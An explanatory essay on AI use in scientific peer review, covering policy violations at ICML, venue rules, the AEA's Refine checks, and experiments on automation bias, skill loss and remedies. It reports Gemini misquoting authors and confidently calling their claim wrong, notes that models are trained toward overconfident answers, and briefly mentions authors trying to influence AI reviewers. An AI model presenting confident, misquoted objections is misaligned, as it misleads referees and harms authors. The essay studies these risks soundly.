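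For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let referees choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 referees used AI after agreeing not to. ICML removed their 795 offending reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated referees had broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues say ICML's check for AI use may have caught only the most careless cases.

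### What the rules require

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues looked up the rules for referees at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule on referees' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs AI-assisted reviewing itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

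Most large publishers ban AI-written reports, and Fichtl and colleagues note that publishers cite confidentiality and accountability as reasons. Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI, 15 forbid referees to upload the manuscript. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* also forbids sharing submissions with AI models that NeurIPS has not approved. But Fichtl and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review, so AI use is far more common than many of the rules allow.

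A ban on uploads protects authors' unpublished work, but it does not address over-reliance where AI is allowed. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* comes closer to addressing this by making referees responsible for the full content of their reviews under both of its policies. But a referee can accept responsibility for an objection without having checked it, and an editor who reads the review cannot tell whether the referee did. Authors may also try to influence AI reviewers, which gives editors another reason to ask where an objection came from.

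### A technical check at economics journals

The American Economic Association (AEA) has adopted AI checking in a narrower form. In August 2026, Rousseau's *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (2026) told members that the AEA's journals would use Refine, the tool behind the exercise on accepted economics papers. The journals will run it only on papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit. They will use it to check technical correctness, not importance, and will not use it to screen submissions in bulk. The Econometric Society also uses Refine in its publication process, according to a statement from the company behind the tool in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

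The AEA gives authors Refine's AI report and encourages them to address only the suggestions they find useful. This is a sensible way to handle false positives, but it also lets authors ignore correct complaints. The AEA did not say in its announcement that anyone will check which suggestions authors ignore, so an editor could be wrong to assume that a revised paper has dealt with everything Refine found.

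The journals also have little outside evidence about how much Refine misses or how often it is wrong. Litvak found that, of the systems he compared, Refine caught the most errors that no other system caught. That makes it a useful addition to human referees, but he did not measure its false positives. Authors in the AEA's pilot overwhelmingly favored using it, but they saw only what it reported and so could not judge what it missed.

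ICML kept AI feedback entirely separate from reviewing. Authors could get comments from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the 2026 deadline, and did so for about 4,500 papers, but ICML did not let referees see the comments.

### Accepting a confident mistake

A wrong AI objection can look just like a right one. In one case from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which expert scientists judged AI reviews point by point, Gemini 3.0 misquoted the authors and then called their claim incorrect. The expert who caught this had been asked to check each point, but a busy referee might have copied the objection. Ben Golub, Refine's co-founder, has said that the later stages of training push models to give overconfident answers instead of saying they don't know, according to a talk summary from Princeton (2025).

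Nobody seems to have tested how many referees accept false objections planted in AI reviews. In the clearest related experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

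Referees should do better than this on objections they can check against the paper. Assessing an objection that calls for judgement, like the one about calibrations in the astrophysics audit, is more like reading a mammogram, and a referee from a neighboring field may well defer to the AI.

Labelling work as AI-written might make people more cautious. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), programmers scrutinised code labelled as AI-written as closely as other code and spent more time on it. But that label was on the work under review, and a referee who is suspicious of an AI-written paper may still trust an AI-written critique of it.

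### Looking only where the AI looked

An AI review can also lead people to find fewer errors on their own. Again, the most detailed evidence is about programmers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs and had 29 experienced developers review the programs, some from scratch and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points on average. They mostly commented on the same lines as ChatGPT, and they found no more of the planted problems than those who started from scratch.

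Suppose the AI finds a share $a$ of the errors and a person then finds a share $h'$ of those the AI missed. If the person keeps all of the AI's correct findings, together they find

$$a + (1-a)\,h'.$$

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%. Treating the mean and median as comparable gives a net gain of 8 percentage points out of the 58 that ChatGPT missed, so $h' = 0.08/0.58$, or about 14%. Developers working alone found 50% of the problems. Had those given ChatGPT's reviews found the same share of what it missed, the total would have been 71%.

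Some of that drop may be because the problems ChatGPT missed were also harder for people to find. But the developers who had ChatGPT's help also looked at less of the code. They commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone across the same number of reviews.

In Brodeur's comparable experiment with researchers, AI-assisted teams checking the reproducibility of studies found fewer major errors than human-only teams. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports that the experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave them up to seven hours. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often (94% and 91%), so they differed mainly in how well they found errors. The AI-assisted teams may have found fewer because they trusted the AI, or because conversations with the 2024 version of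 ChatGPT used up time they could have spent reading the code.

Neither experiment gave people a clean report, which would give them even less reason to keep looking. A 2023 study by Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch tested something fairly close to this. People inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

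### Losing the skill to check

A person can supervise an audit only if they could have found at least some of the errors themselves. Referees learn to do this partly by refereeing, and several participants in the AAAI survey worried that relying on AI would erode the skill. No experiment has followed referees for long enough to show whether it does.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The quiz came soon after the task, so it measured how much the programmers had learned, not whether they had lost skills they already had.

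Experts may also lose skills when they rely on AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that Polish endoscopists detected a precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI assistance came into use and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

But the way people use AI makes a difference. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared AI help during training with AI help during the task itself in cancer diagnosis. People who had AI only during training had slightly higher recall than those who had it only during the task (74.7% versus 70.6%). People who had it at both stages were more accurate than those who had it only during the task (81.3% versus 75.5%). A young referee might similarly learn more by writing a review and then studying what the AI found than by editing the AI's review.

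### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Authors expect referees to catch their mistakes, referees expect authors to have checked their own algebra, and editors expect referees to have read the proof. When an AI writes the review, they also rely on a system that, unlike them, cannot be embarrassed or punished. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay about the ICML rejections, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it.

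There seems to be no experiment on how AI reviews affect referees' or editors' sense of responsibility. The nearest is the circuit-board study, which Cymek and colleagues designed to look for social loafing (people making less effort in a group). The loss it found was small, about one defect in five. The people who worked after the robot still inspected almost the entire board, took their time, and rated their effort as high, but the researchers suspect that they looked with less attention. That is more troubling for a supervisor than the size of the loss, because someone watching them would have seen careful inspectors.

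The same problem makes it hard to confirm that a referee has supervised an AI. A conference can record that a referee opened the AI's report, spent an hour on the page and ticked a box, but these records don't show whether the referee tried to refute the findings or looked for anything else.

### Too much to check, and too little to find

Even a conscientious referee may not have time to check every concern in an AI review. Fichtl and colleagues' GPT-5 reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, and contained a median of 36 separate concerns. A referee with two hours for the paper would have just over three minutes for each concern and no time left to read the paper independently. AAAI's participants also complained about long AI reviews and the extra work they caused.

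Better AI does not necessarily make checking faster. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a code review that was presented as automatic and correctly identified every planted problem. These developers saved no time compared with developers who worked alone, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. AI may therefore save a journal's referees time only when they skip the checking.

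Highly reliable AI creates the opposite difficulty, because its errors are rare and people often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that referees who check AI findings behave the same way. If half of the AI's findings are wrong, the referees let through 3.5 wrong findings per 100 checked. If only one in 100 is wrong, they let through 0.3. The better AI still leads to fewer mistakes, but the referees now catch only 70% of its wrong findings instead of 93%. An editor who assumed that they still caught 93% would overestimate the value of human checking when the AI seemed most trustworthy.

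### Remedies that people have tested

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer has submitted their comments. This keeps the reviewer's search for problems independent, because they have no AI report to follow. The ICLR trial also provided its feedback after reviewers had submitted their comments.

It is less clear whether this order also helps people judge the AI's findings. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to an opinion seems to have made them more attached to it. Similarly, a referee who has already called a proof correct may be slow to admit that the AI has found a gap in it.

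*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) plans a test of this with students acting as reviewers. After locking in a first review, some will see AI feedback and others will continue alone for the same length of time, since a second look alone may turn up more errors. The researchers will count how many major concerns are correct, how many are mistaken, and how often reviewers change their minds for the worse. They have no results yet.

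Planted errors can test both the AI and the people who check its work. Airports add images of fictitious weapons to scans of real luggage, which shows whether screeners are paying attention and gives them something to find. In a 2007 follow-up study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when they had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback.

A journal could do something similar by adding a few false objections to the AI reports its referees receive and removing them before the authors see the reports. If a referee accepted 4 of 20 such objections over a year, the estimated acceptance rate would be 20%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is too imprecise for ranking individual referees, but pooling results from 50 referees would show the journal how reliably they catch false objections. To test whether referees catch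 errors that the AI misses, the journal would have to plant an error in the paper and give the referee an AI report that doesn't mention it. Apparently nobody has tried this yet.

Another safeguard is to ask the authors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organizers of a project to reproduce ICML papers withdrew a claim that one paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In other projects, authors confirmed discrepancies and repaired their code. Like King and Worthington's proposal for journals, this safeguard helps against false findings but not missed errors.

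### The cost of refusing a useful check

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that today's AI systems should not produce reviews. But a journal that turns down a check also lets through the errors it would have caught, and those errors are harder to blame on anyone. Human referees working alone miss most planted errors.

AI help does not always make people careless. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check the paperwork in debt cases that courts decide without hearing the defendant. With the assistant, people were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. The study found no evidence that they missed more defects, but the sample contained few defects. The AI's work is easier to check in this task than in refereeing, because each case has to meet a fixed list of requirements and the assistant cites the documents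 it relies on.

The formula for combined recall shows when over-reliance would cancel the benefit. Take the worst case, in which referees who receive an AI report stop looking for errors entirely, so that $h' = 0$. An AI that finds 96% of the errors planted in clinical trials would still beat three unaided referees, who together find about 61%. Now suppose that only a share $v$ of real errors are of kinds the AI can find, that it finds 96% of those and none of the rest, and that referees do equally well on both. Even with completely idle referees, the AI does better if

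$$0.96\,v > 0.61,$$

which means that $v$ must be above about 64%. Below that, the journal would have caught more errors without the AI. If referees keep looking, it gains from the AI at any value of $v$ above zero, at least until the time they spend on false findings starts to displace their own reading.

Bans also do not keep AI out of reviewing, as the 506 referees at ICML showed. When a referee uses AI secretly, the review is unlabeled, and the editor has no reason to check its objections more closely. A venue that runs the AI itself can choose the model, label the review and control when referees see it. It can also answer the main objection about confidentiality. AAAI arranged for OpenAI not to retain the papers, and the AEA says that Refine has similar commitments from its providers.
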